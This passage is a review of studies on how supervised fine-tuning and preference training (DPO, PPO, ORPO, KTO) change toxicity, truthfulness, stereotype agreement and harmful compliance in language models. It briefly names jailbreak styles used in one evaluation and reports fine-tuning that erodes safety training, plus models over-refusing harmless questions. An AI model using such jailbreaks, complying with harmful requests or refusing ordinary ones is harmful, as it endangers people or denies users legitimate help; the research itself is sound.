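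Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the same models before any assistant training, after SFT, and after preference training. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. They did not run PPO or DPO on the base models, so the study shows the effect of each stage in the usual pipeline, but not the effect of preference training without SFT.

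To measure toxicity, the team took about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that easily elicit toxic text and another 1,200 that are not toxic. The models continued each prompt five times, with an instruction either to respect human morals or to be toxic and rude. The team then used Perspective API to calculate expected maximum toxicity.

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after PPO or DPO, with both kinds of prompt and both instructions. The changes varied from model to model, and Li and colleagues consider the net effect negligible and probably within the margin of error.

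To explain the pattern, they ran the same classifier on the training data:

| Answers in HH-RLHF | Average toxicity | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.13 | 5.7% |
| Rejected | 0.18 | 8.6% |

On their account, SFT copies some of the toxicity in the chosen answers. The rejected answers are usually even more toxic, so PPO and DPO then reduce toxicity. This reduction need not be as large as the earlier rise. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, also found toxic chosen answers when they cleaned HH-RLHF with the help of GPT-4. They removed those pairs because training a model to prefer a toxic answer could teach it to write toxic answers more often.

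The explanation is plausible, but comparing chosen with rejected answers can't establish the part about SFT, because SFT never uses the rejected ones. SFT should raise toxicity only if the chosen answers are more toxic than the base model's own replies to the same messages would be. Li and colleagues do not report how the two compare.

They do try to trace the changes to individual training examples with an influence function. This estimates how much the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

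$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The two gradients show how each example would change the model's parameters, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how sensitive that loss is to each change. The team rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, with positive values for examples that push toward the observed change. For SFT, the average toxicity score was 0.028 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.017 for Llama-7B. These low averages are consistent with the small change in toxicity, though they could also mean that a few examples caused most of the change.

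The classifier scores may also explain why preference training on this dataset has only a small effect on toxicity. In more than nine pairs out of ten, the rejected answer is not highly toxic, so a model learns little about toxic wording from the pair. It can still learn something about harm from many of those pairs. In one example from Li and colleagues, the user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The rejected answer recommends night, to avoid the security cameras, and the chosen one claims not to be familiar with the subject. Neither answer is rude, so a toxicity classifier would probably give them similar scores.

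### What changed after the preprint

The study first appeared in April 2024 as a preprint, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), with larger effects. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, expected maximum toxicity on the toxic prompts was 0.506 before training, 0.541 after SFT, 0.597 after PPO and 0.497 after DPO. PPO therefore added to the rise from SFT, while DPO ended slightly below the base model. The preprint also gives average toxicity for five sizes of Pythia on the same prompts:

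| Parameters | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.062 | 0.160 |
| 160 million | 0.290 | 0.312 | 0.251 | 0.207 |
| 410 million | 0.371 | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.248 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.465 | 0.324 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.413 | 0.436 | 0.454 | 0.402 |

SFT changed the average toxicity score by at most 0.023, lowering it at two of the five model sizes. DPO lowered the score at every size, but the reduction shrank from 0.123 at 410 million parameters to 0.011 at 6.9 billion. PPO lowered toxicity in the two smallest models and raised it in the two largest.

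For the final version, the team dropped the three smallest models and added Pythia-1.4B and Llama-7B, after finding that models below 1.4 billion parameters did not reliably answer in the required format. They also scored yes-or-no questions by the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The final results no longer showed the large rise after PPO.

Other findings reversed between the two versions. In the preprint, DPO made models worse at recognising immoral actions and better at protecting private information, while in the final version it did the reverse. The results evidently depend a good deal on the details of the set-up, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the small differences in toxicity in either version.

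The reward model may explain some of PPO's behaviour. In the final version, Li and colleagues used a public reward model built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and report that it ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-J reward model on their cleaned version of HH-RLHF. It ranked 66.1% of the basic helpfulness pairs correctly but only 45.3% of the harmlessness pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The two reward models may or may not be the same. If they are, PPO got little reward for making answers less toxic, and could even have learned to prefer the more harmful ones.

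### A very low learning rate

Li and colleagues trained their two largest models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$ at every stage. The learning rate determines roughly how far each update moves the model's parameters. For Pythia-1.4B, they used a rate 50 times as high, $10^{-6}$, in both SFT and DPO. Chehbouni and colleagues, whose models included Pythia 2.8B, also chose $10^{-6}$ for DPO on this dataset after tuning the rate. Li and colleagues made perhaps seven times as many updates, because they used smaller batches and an extra pass over the data, but this offsets only part of the difference in learning rate.

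Training at such low learning rates could leave toxicity almost unchanged with either method. The results for the two largest models are therefore weak evidence that SFT and preference training have no effect on toxicity at more typical learning rates.

The training did sharply increase these models' agreement with stereotypes, and it made their output more predictable. The paper reports that Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on its own text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, fell from 6.55 to 6.08 after SFT. The perplexity figures are a little suspect, however, because the preprint gives −6.78 and −6.55 as average log-probabilities for the 2.8B and 6.9B base models, while the final version gives 6.78 and 6.55 as their perplexities. A log-probability of −6.55 would mean a perplexity of about 700, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

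The low learning rate also can't fully explain why PPO's effect vanished between the two versions. In the preprint, PPO raised toxicity most in the 2.8B model. In the final version, the team trained that model with a PPO learning rate 100 times the rate used for the largest models, and its toxicity still changed little.

### Truthfulness and agreement with stereotypes

Both versions report that training made the models less truthful and more likely to agree with stereotypes. In the final version, SFT caused most of each change.

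Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model had to pick the correct answer from four or five options and repeat it. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and the two preference methods. This appears to be a relative fall, so a score of 40% would become 30%.

This is some of the better evidence for the ByteDance claim that SFT erodes knowledge, because it compares the same model before and after training on HH-RLHF. But the answer format could again explain part of the apparent loss. The base models answered by repeating one of the options 91.8% to 100% of the time, and the paper doesn't report this rate for the trained models. If SFT taught them to reply in their own words, some correct answers would have been counted as wrong.

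To measure stereotypes, the team gave the models 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups and asked whether they agreed. The models agreed less than 40% of the time before training and more than 80% of the time after PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy.

A general shift toward answering "yes" would explain this result equally well, and would also explain the study's one clear improvement, which was on a test of morality. The models read 983 descriptions of immoral actions and answered whether each was wrong. On average, the base models failed to condemn 56.8% of them, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. "Yes" was always the right answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on morality and the worst possible score on stereotypes. The morality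 test included no innocent actions, so it can't show whether the models learned to tell right from wrong.

The models also became about 12% more likely, on average, to reveal private information that the user had asked them to protect. Most of that increase came from PPO and DPO rather than SFT.

### Five methods and safety-labelled pairs

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used pairs with one answer labelled safe and the other unsafe, whereas HH-RLHF only ranks the two answers. They started with a LLaMA-7B model that had already undergone SFT on ordinary instructions, then trained separate versions with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of instruction data and 10,796 safety pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and a reward model selects one, with no further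 training.

A much larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged the answers against reference answers. The table gives results in percent on data unlike the training data, at a low sampling temperature. Cells with two numbers give results for BeaverTails then DataAdvisor (harmful requests), or for AlpacaEval then Sequential Instructions (ordinary requests).

| Method | Safety score | Harmful requests answered | Wrongful refusals | Factuality |
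|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.3 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 91.4 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 62.0 / 75.8 |
| Best of 16 | 63.4 / 41.0 | 54.0 / 88.1 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 64.0 / 79.5 |
| ORPO | 73.1 / 66.5 | 39.0 / 50.1 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 64.2 / 77.1 |
| KTO | 78.5 / 75.3 | 31.2 / 37.1 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 83.9 |
| DPO | 90.5 / 98.2 | 12.6 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 0.4 | 63.4 / 82.7 |
| PPO | 85.7 / 99.5 | 18.0 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 74.5 |

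DPO and PPO improved safety most. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model gave a harmful answer to 91.4% of the requests, compared with 2.6% for DPO and 0.4% for PPO. The safety score understates the difference because a third of it depends on how often a model refuses ordinary requests, and the SFT model rarely did.

The study by Janiak and colleagues is good evidence that preference training on clearly labelled pairs works, but it is a poor comparison with SFT. The SFT model was not trained on any of the safety data, including the safe answers. Every preference method also started from that SFT model, so the study doesn't show what happens without a supervised stage. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of adding safety preferences.

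ORPO's results are the best indication of how SFT on the safe answers might have done, since most of its loss comes from copying the chosen answer. It reduced harmful answers from 17.4% to 7.4% on requests similar to the training data, but still answered 39% and 50% of the requests in the two unfamiliar sets. Janiak and colleagues suspect that its supervised component limits how well it generalises. That is plausible, but ORPO also has no reference model and used a different learning rate, so a plain SFT run would be a better test.

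The low rates of wrongful refusal should be interpreted with caution because they were measured on ordinary instructions, which are unlikely to trigger over-refusal. The researchers also tuned PPO's KL penalty to avoid wrongful refusals, after seeing them rise steeply when the model moved too far from its starting point.

The factuality scores show no clear loss from preference training, except perhaps with PPO. The score is the share of answers that the judge considered at least as accurate as the reference. KTO and DPO beat the SFT model on both sets, by between 1 and 8 points. PPO scored lower than SFT, but another table in the paper implies PPO scores of 65.7% and 84.2%, which would be level with KTO. The answers in that table's PPO row are also much wordier, so the row may describe a different PPO model. The judge agreed with human annotators only 77.6% of the time on factuality, compared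 with 98.4% on harmfulness, so the safety results are much more reliable.

The ranking of methods also changed with the base model. On Alibaba's Qwen2, the model trained with KTO answered 16.9% and 15.8% of the harmful requests in the two unfamiliar sets, while the model trained with DPO answered about 42% in each.

### SFT and DPO from the same base model

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the ByteDance claim directly in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. In more than 300 runs, they trained Mistral 7B, LLaMA-7B and an assistant version of each with either SFT or DPO. Some runs applied DPO to the Mistral base model with no supervised stage. They trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, and on similar halves they made from BeaverTails, a dataset with fuller answers, each labeled for safety.

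To save memory, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and QLoRA, which also stores the frozen parameters at lower precision. The table gives the QLoRA results for the Mistral base model, with SFT first and DPO second in each cell. For toxicity, a classifier scored continuations of 1,000 severe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and higher scores mean less toxic text.

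| Training data | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.0 | 39.5 | 1.26 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 55.4 / 48.4 | 40.2 / 14.9 | 0.88 / 3.20 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 57.1 / 58.3 | 40.8 / 39.7 | 1.06 / 3.23 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 58.3 / 59.0 | 40.9 / 40.2 | 1.86 / −3.70 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 58.9 / 59.4 | 41.7 / 41.8 | 1.57 / −9.38 |

On HH-RLHF, the toxicity results match the ByteDance claim. SFT with both halves of the data made the model somewhat more toxic than its base version, and DPO made it much less toxic. Unlike the ByteDance team, Thakkar and colleagues give a score for the base model, so the rise after SFT is visible.

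The results reversed on BeaverTails, where SFT made the model less toxic and DPO made it far more toxic. The SFT runs used the same base model, method and settings on both datasets, so SFT most likely had opposite effects because the model learned to copy different answers. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation and counts against the idea that SFT makes models more toxic in general.

The knowledge results are stronger evidence against the ByteDance claim. On HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, SFT lowered the base model's MMLU score by 3.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 10.6, almost a third of its margin over guessing. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, DPO lowered the score from 39.5% to 14.9%, and SFT did not lower it. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on low-quality data. Many of the "harmless" answers in HH-RLHF decline to respond, and a model that learned to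 do the same would do badly on BBH, which requires an exact answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from evasiveness or a changed answer format rather than forgetting.

The results on the helpfulness half of the data best support skipping SFT. DPO lowered the MMLU score by 0.7 points, while SFT lowered it by 1.9, and the DPO model was much less toxic. Mistral-Plus was also trained mostly on helpfulness pairs, which may explain much of its good results.

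SFT was still better at turning the Mistral base model into an assistant on the better dataset. After training on BeaverTails' harmlessness pairs, the SFT model won 7.3% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the DPO model won 4.0%. With the helpfulness pairs, the win rates were 7.1% for SFT and 3.6% for DPO. SFT was also better for LLaMA-7B, but DPO was generally better for the two models that were already assistants. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that base models align better with SFT and assistants with DPO, and they recommend using SFT first, then DPO.

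However, SFT and DPO used different learning rates ($2\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$), and DPO adapted more kinds of layer. Switching from QLoRA to LoRA also changed the toxicity score after DPO on BeaverTails' harmlessness pairs from −3.70 to 0.64, so the exact size of that failure isn't reliable. The score after DPO on the helpfulness pairs barely changed.

### A small model tested on 50 prompts

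SFT also outperformed DPO in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025). Pant trained three versions of OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, using SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO. A separate reward model scored each model's answers to 50 prompts about violent subjects and 50 ordinary ones. Pant counted an answer as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and as helpful if it scored above −2.

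| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average score on violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 |

The gains in helpfulness are large enough to take seriously, but the differences in harmlessness are not. With 50 prompts, each answer counts for two percentage points, so DPO produced only three fewer harmless answers than the base model and six fewer than SFT. The average harmlessness scores are almost the same for all four models, and DPO's is slightly better than the base model's. A different cut-off for counting an answer as harmless could easily have changed the ranking.

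SFT also received more training than DPO. SFT updated the whole model over two passes through the data, while DPO used LoRA for one pass because of limited computing power. Pant also notes that the base model often wrote empty or irrelevant replies. The reward model scores the general quality of an answer, so a low score does not necessarily mean the answer was harmful. For example, an irrelevant reply to a violent request may be harmless.

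### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the chosen answers explains most of the disagreement about whether SFT raises or lowers toxicity. SFT raised toxicity slightly in most of the tests on HH-RLHF, where many chosen answers are bad, and lowered it on BeaverTails. It also lowered toxicity when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers from selected contractors. Pant found that SFT on HH-RLHF slightly improved harmlessness, which doesn't fit the pattern, but the difference was three answers out of 50, which could be chance, and the score didn't measure toxicity.

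The starting model seems to matter more for preference training. DPO changes the relative probability of two stored answers, which doesn't necessarily teach a base model to write a good answer from start to finish. Janiak and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an SFT model, while Pant and Thakkar and colleagues ran into it when they started from a base model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which trains a small add-on to make an existing model safer, describes a similar trade-off. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, and DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text. Using both improved safety more than SFT alone did, without degrading the text.

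Saeidi and colleagues also applied DPO to the Mistral base model, and its MMLU score didn't fall, so a weak starting point doesn't fully explain the damage. They used general chat data and a learning rate one hundredth of the one Thakkar and colleagues used. The two rates aren't directly comparable because LoRA normally needs a higher one, but either gentler training or better preference pairs could have prevented the damage.

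The studies also used different measures. Li et al. and Thakkar et al. scored the wording of sentences the model continued, while Janiak et al. counted harmful answers to requests. Preference training could therefore have a negligible effect on the first measure and a very large effect on the second, even in the same model. The safety pairs that Janiak et al. used teach a model which requests to decline, but do much less to discourage swear words when it finishes someone else's sentence.

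## Toxicity after fine-tuning chat models on ordinary instructions

Developers often download a finished chat model and fine-tune it on their own examples. This can make the model more toxic, or more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. ByteDance started from the Mistral 7B base model, which had no safety training to lose, so this effect is not evidence for the ByteDance claim.

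The evidence that SFT raises toxicity is strongest when it overwrites a chat model's earlier safety training. Training a base model on data that includes safe answers to harmful requests makes harmful answers less common. Without such examples, the effect depends on the dataset, though toxicity falls more often than it rises.

### Six chat models fine-tuned on Dolly

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They compared base models with the chat versions their developers had made from them. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each chat model for one pass on Dolly, a Databricks dataset of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising text, and is not meant to contain toxic content.

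The test used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the prompts in that dataset with a "severe toxicity" score above 0.75, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model generated one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, always using the most probable next token. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier is meant to detect abuse aimed at a group, such as an ethnicity or a religion, so ordinary swearing does not necessarily count.

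The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | All prompts: base | Chat | Chat, then Dolly | Severe prompts: base | Chat | Chat, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
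| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 | – | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 | – | 6.8 | 11.1 |

The developers' tuning lowered toxicity in all four models that have a public base version. This tuning included more than SFT. Meta, for example, also used reinforcement learning on safety data for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset then raised the overall toxicity rate by at least 2.5 percentage points in every model except Llama 2. Gemma 2B changed most, from about 26 toxic continuations to about 211, and its rate on the severe prompts rose by 13.1 points. On the random prompts, toxicity stayed fairly rare even after fine-tuning on Dolly, at 1.4% to 3.7%.

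To check whether the differences were real, Hawkins and colleagues analysed the raw scores instead of the share above 0.5. They modelled the score of continuation $i$ from model $j$ as

$$y_{ij} \sim t(\nu, \mu_j, \sigma_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the model's mean score, $\sigma_j$ is the spread, and $\nu$ sets how common extreme scores are. From this they estimated a range of plausible values for the difference between two models' means, and called a difference credible if the range excluded zero. Every change described above passed, and the small drop in Llama 2 after Dolly did not.

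They chose this method because, with thousands of outputs, a conventional significance test can flag differences too small to matter. But the method uses a t-distribution, which reduces the influence of extreme scores on the estimated mean, and here the extreme scores are the toxic answers. The plain percentages are therefore probably a better guide to the size of the differences. The analysis also covers only variation between prompts. The team tuned each model on Dolly once, so another run might have given somewhat different rates, though rises in five of the six models are unlikely to be chance.

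Toxicity was harder to predict in models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded. On the severe prompts, a German-language version of Llama 3.1 was less toxic than the original (5.7% against 7.2%), and a Chinese one was more toxic (10.2%). Over all prompts, one "uncensored" version of Llama 2 reached 10.0%, but a version of Gemma 2 altered to refuse less stayed at 0.8%. Toxicity rose from 3.5% to 10.0% in a Phi-3 variant whose name suggests it was trained with ORPO. Its training data are unknown, but a preference loss evidently does not guarantee low toxicity.

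### Forgotten safety training or copied answers

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the change in toxicity. If fine-tuning undoes the model's safety training, its toxicity should move back toward that of its base model. If the model learns new behavior from the fine-tuning data, different models fine-tuned on the same data should end up about equally toxic.

The results partly fit both explanations, forgetting and copying. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B regained 86% and 90% of the toxicity that their developers had removed, which looks like forgetting. But Gemma 2B ended well above its base model, and Llama 2 stayed well below its own. Toxicity across the six chat models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after. Among the four with public base versions, the one with the most toxic base model ended up the least toxic, and the one with the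 least toxic base model ended up the most toxic. That favours copying, although four models is a very small sample.

The two causes can also work together. A dataset of helpful answers with hardly any refusals teaches the model to comply, whether or not it can still recognize harmful content. The most useful additional experiment would have been to train the base models on Dolly as well.

### Instruction data on base models

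*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) comes closest to that experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base models on one instruction dataset at a time and measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful text about particular groups. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs for some of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.4 | 82.6 |
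| Self-Instruct | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Alpaca | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning on Dolly made both base models somewhat less toxic, but it made most of the chat models in the Oxford study more toxic. The tests and models differ, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable, but the opposite directions are what one would expect if the chat models were losing something the base models never had.

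The full set covers twelve individual datasets at two model sizes, and toxicity rose in only 3 of the 24 runs. Two of those used Self-Instruct, whose answers came from the base version of GPT-3, and the other used programming examples. SFT on a base model can therefore raise toxicity even when nobody intended the data to be harmful, but it usually doesn't. The rise that other researchers found after SFT on HH-RLHF, where some of the chosen answers are toxic, is another exception.

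ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca, the two datasets with the lowest toxicity, contain answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which already had safety training. Models can learn to refuse from such answers even if nobody deliberately adds safety examples. The researchers suspect that their models learned this behavior too strongly, because the larger ones produced less toxic text than ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. The effect of supervised fine-tuning without safety examples is therefore hard to test with data written by another chat model.

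In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and added between 0 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5. The model without added examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful.

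Adding the safety examples barely lowered scores on three standard benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the 7B model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. With 2,000, however, the model showed over-refusal on more than half of a set of 50 harmless questions. Models that had learned from safe answers to questions such as how to break into a house still complied more often when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide.

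Bianchi and colleagues did not test the untuned base models, so the 44 unsafe answers do not show that Alpaca made LLaMA more harmful. Even if they had, irrelevant replies could have made a base model look safer than it was. The experiment does show that a few hundred training examples can make a large difference to an assistant's safety, even with the same SFT loss.

### Harmful compliance and toxic wording

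When SFT overwrites safety training, its effect on compliance with harmful requests is better documented than its effect on toxicity. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made both Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo more compliant with these requests, though less so than training on deliberately harmful examples. They proposed that the models lose their safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

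The effect also appears in larger and newer models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning chat models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on Dolly for one epoch substantially raised their harmfulness scores, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning may make a chat model comply with more harmful requests without making its wording more toxic. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama 2 7B Chat became more compliant in tests by Qi and colleagues, but its toxicity hardly changed in the Oxford study. The comparison is only suggestive, because Qi and colleagues updated all the model's parameters while the Oxford team used LoRA.

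Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, using versions of both datasets without safety-related questions. They then counted how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench the models fulfilled. When a model fulfilled a request to write hate speech, they also scored the toxicity of its answer with Perspective API.

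Fine-tuning raised compliance in every case. Fine-tuning on Dolly also raised the mean and maximum toxicity of Mistral's hate-speech answers, though the mean stayed around 0.3. Llama's mean toxicity changed much less. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, the tuned Mistral wrote a list of abuse that scored 0.90 for toxicity, while the tuned Llama made a vague remark about the economy that scored 0.04. The compliance test counted both requests as fulfilled. Llama refused another request and called the user xenophobic, and that refusal scored 0.55.

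The toxicity figures include only fulfilled requests, so the set of scored answers changes as compliance rises. Mistral may have started fulfilling nastier requests as well as writing more abusively. The result also comes from one fine-tuned copy of each model, which the team tested five times at each stage of training.

### How much repeated runs differ

When measuring compliance with harmful requests, Fraser and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. After four passes over Dolly, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests between models trained with the same data and settings. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single copy when the model sampled its answers, usually more for the fine-tuned models than for the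 originals. In response to one prompt about Asian students, the same model once rebuked the user and once wrote racist abuse.

A difference of a few points between two fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence if each comes from a single run. In every case, the rise from the original model to the fine-tuned one was larger than this variation.

The team also had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer after one pass. The questions and training method were the same, so the unfamiliar answers must have caused most of the harm. This supports the copying explanation, but training a model on its own answers also changes it less, so it would forget less too.

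The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the pretrained versions, so it is unclear which the team used. If it used the pretrained versions, the experiment shows the effect of SFT without safety examples on base models, and some of the extra compliance may come from the models learning to answer requests at all. Mistral's increase in toxicity would then be another exception to the usual decrease, and would be more relevant to the ByteDance claim than the paper's framing suggests.

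Fraser and colleagues got a different combination of results from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through the company's own service. The model fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but some of its answers were more toxic, including a death threat. OpenAI checks fine-tuned models against its usage policies before releasing them and may add other protections, so this result is weak evidence of what the fine-tuning did by itself.

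### Six training objectives

A different loss might protect the model better if copying answers were the main problem. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and three variants of SFT on chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. One variant adds a KL penalty. Another, conditional fine-tuning, marks examples with a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe". The third, inoculation prompting, adds a request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will show that behaviour only on request.

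The training data were ordinary mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks. To test robustness, the team sent the models harmful requests using five kinds of jailbreak, which are ways of wording a request to get around a refusal. One has the model play a character that can "do anything now", and another translates the request into Zulu.

With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the six objectives gave similar results. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the results diverged, and jailbreaks worked increasingly well on the models trained with SFT and DPO. The models trained with ORPO resisted jailbreaks best. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time on the ORPO version of Llama 3.1 8B and 9.3% on the inoculated version, but the ORPO version scored much lower in mathematics, at 60.0% compared with 73.5%.

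The ranking is less clear when results are averaged over all training budgets. For the Llama model trained on GSM8K, the success rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO, 9.5% with conditional fine-tuning, 10.1% with inoculation and 11.5% with the KL penalty. SFT and DPO, supposedly the most vulnerable, have the second and third lowest rates. Including the small budgets should shrink the differences between objectives but not reverse them. Only ORPO's advantage on GSM8K looks at all reliable. On the other three datasets, all the averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points.

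Even that result may not come from the objective. The DPO and ORPO pairs included unsafe answers as the rejected ones, while plain SFT trained without them, so the methods did not use quite the same data. Even with this extra information, DPO did only about as well as SFT. The paper's formula for DPO also omits the reference model, and if the code did too, nothing kept the model close to its starting point.

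This is evidence against a general rule that preference training protects a model and SFT does not. It is weaker evidence about toxicity, because jailbreak success measures compliance. Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran ToxiGen, and for most objectives the scores stayed roughly stable as training continued.

### Reasoning models

Training for reasoning is another common way to alter a chat model. In a June 2026 audit, Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants of the same family and size, under three kinds of instruction. They report that average toxicity under neutral instructions was highest for reasoning models made with SFT, at 41.9%, compared with 31.4% for those made with GRPO, 20.3% for those distilled from a stronger model, and 17.7% for the ordinary assistants.

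But the 17.7% is an average over all five assistants, and each group of reasoning models had a different subset of those assistants as its baselines. The table shows the comparison recalculated from each model's scores. Each cell gives the average for the matching baseline assistants, then the average for the reasoning models.

| Reasoning training | Neutral instruction | Told to avoid toxicity | Told to be toxic |
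|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (3 models) | 24.0 / 41.9 | 18.7 / 40.9 | 47.5 / 49.2 |
| GRPO (3 models) | 9.7 / 31.4 | 6.8 / 20.9 | 22.7 / 44.9 |
| Distillation (4 models) | 20.0 / 20.3 | 15.6 / 13.8 | 37.7 / 45.1 |

With neutral instructions, the gap is 18 points for SFT and almost 22 for GRPO, so reinforcement learning is slightly worse. The distilled models are level with their baselines on average, but individual models differ widely. The 7B Qwen model is 17 points less toxic than its baseline assistant, while the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama models are each more than 11 points more toxic.

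Some of the reasoning models were also not trained from the assistants they are compared with. DeepSeek built its distilled models by SFT of base models on output from its R1 model, so there was no chat training to overwrite. DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, started from the distilled 1.5B model. Its toxicity score was 23.6 and the distilled model's was 23.3, so reinforcement learning barely changed the score. Kini and colleagues list an 11.7-point rise for DeepScaleR because they compare it with a Qwen assistant instead.

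The three SFT models, from the s1.1 series, barely responded to instructions about toxicity, averaging 41.9 with neutral instructions and 40.9 when told to avoid toxic content. Under neutral instructions, they all scored between 40 and 45, although the matching assistants ranged from 12 to 33. As with Dolly, models with quite different starting points ended up about equally toxic after the same kind of training. The decline went well beyond toxicity, since the SFT models also refused about 74% of questions about news from 2023 and almost never answered one correctly.

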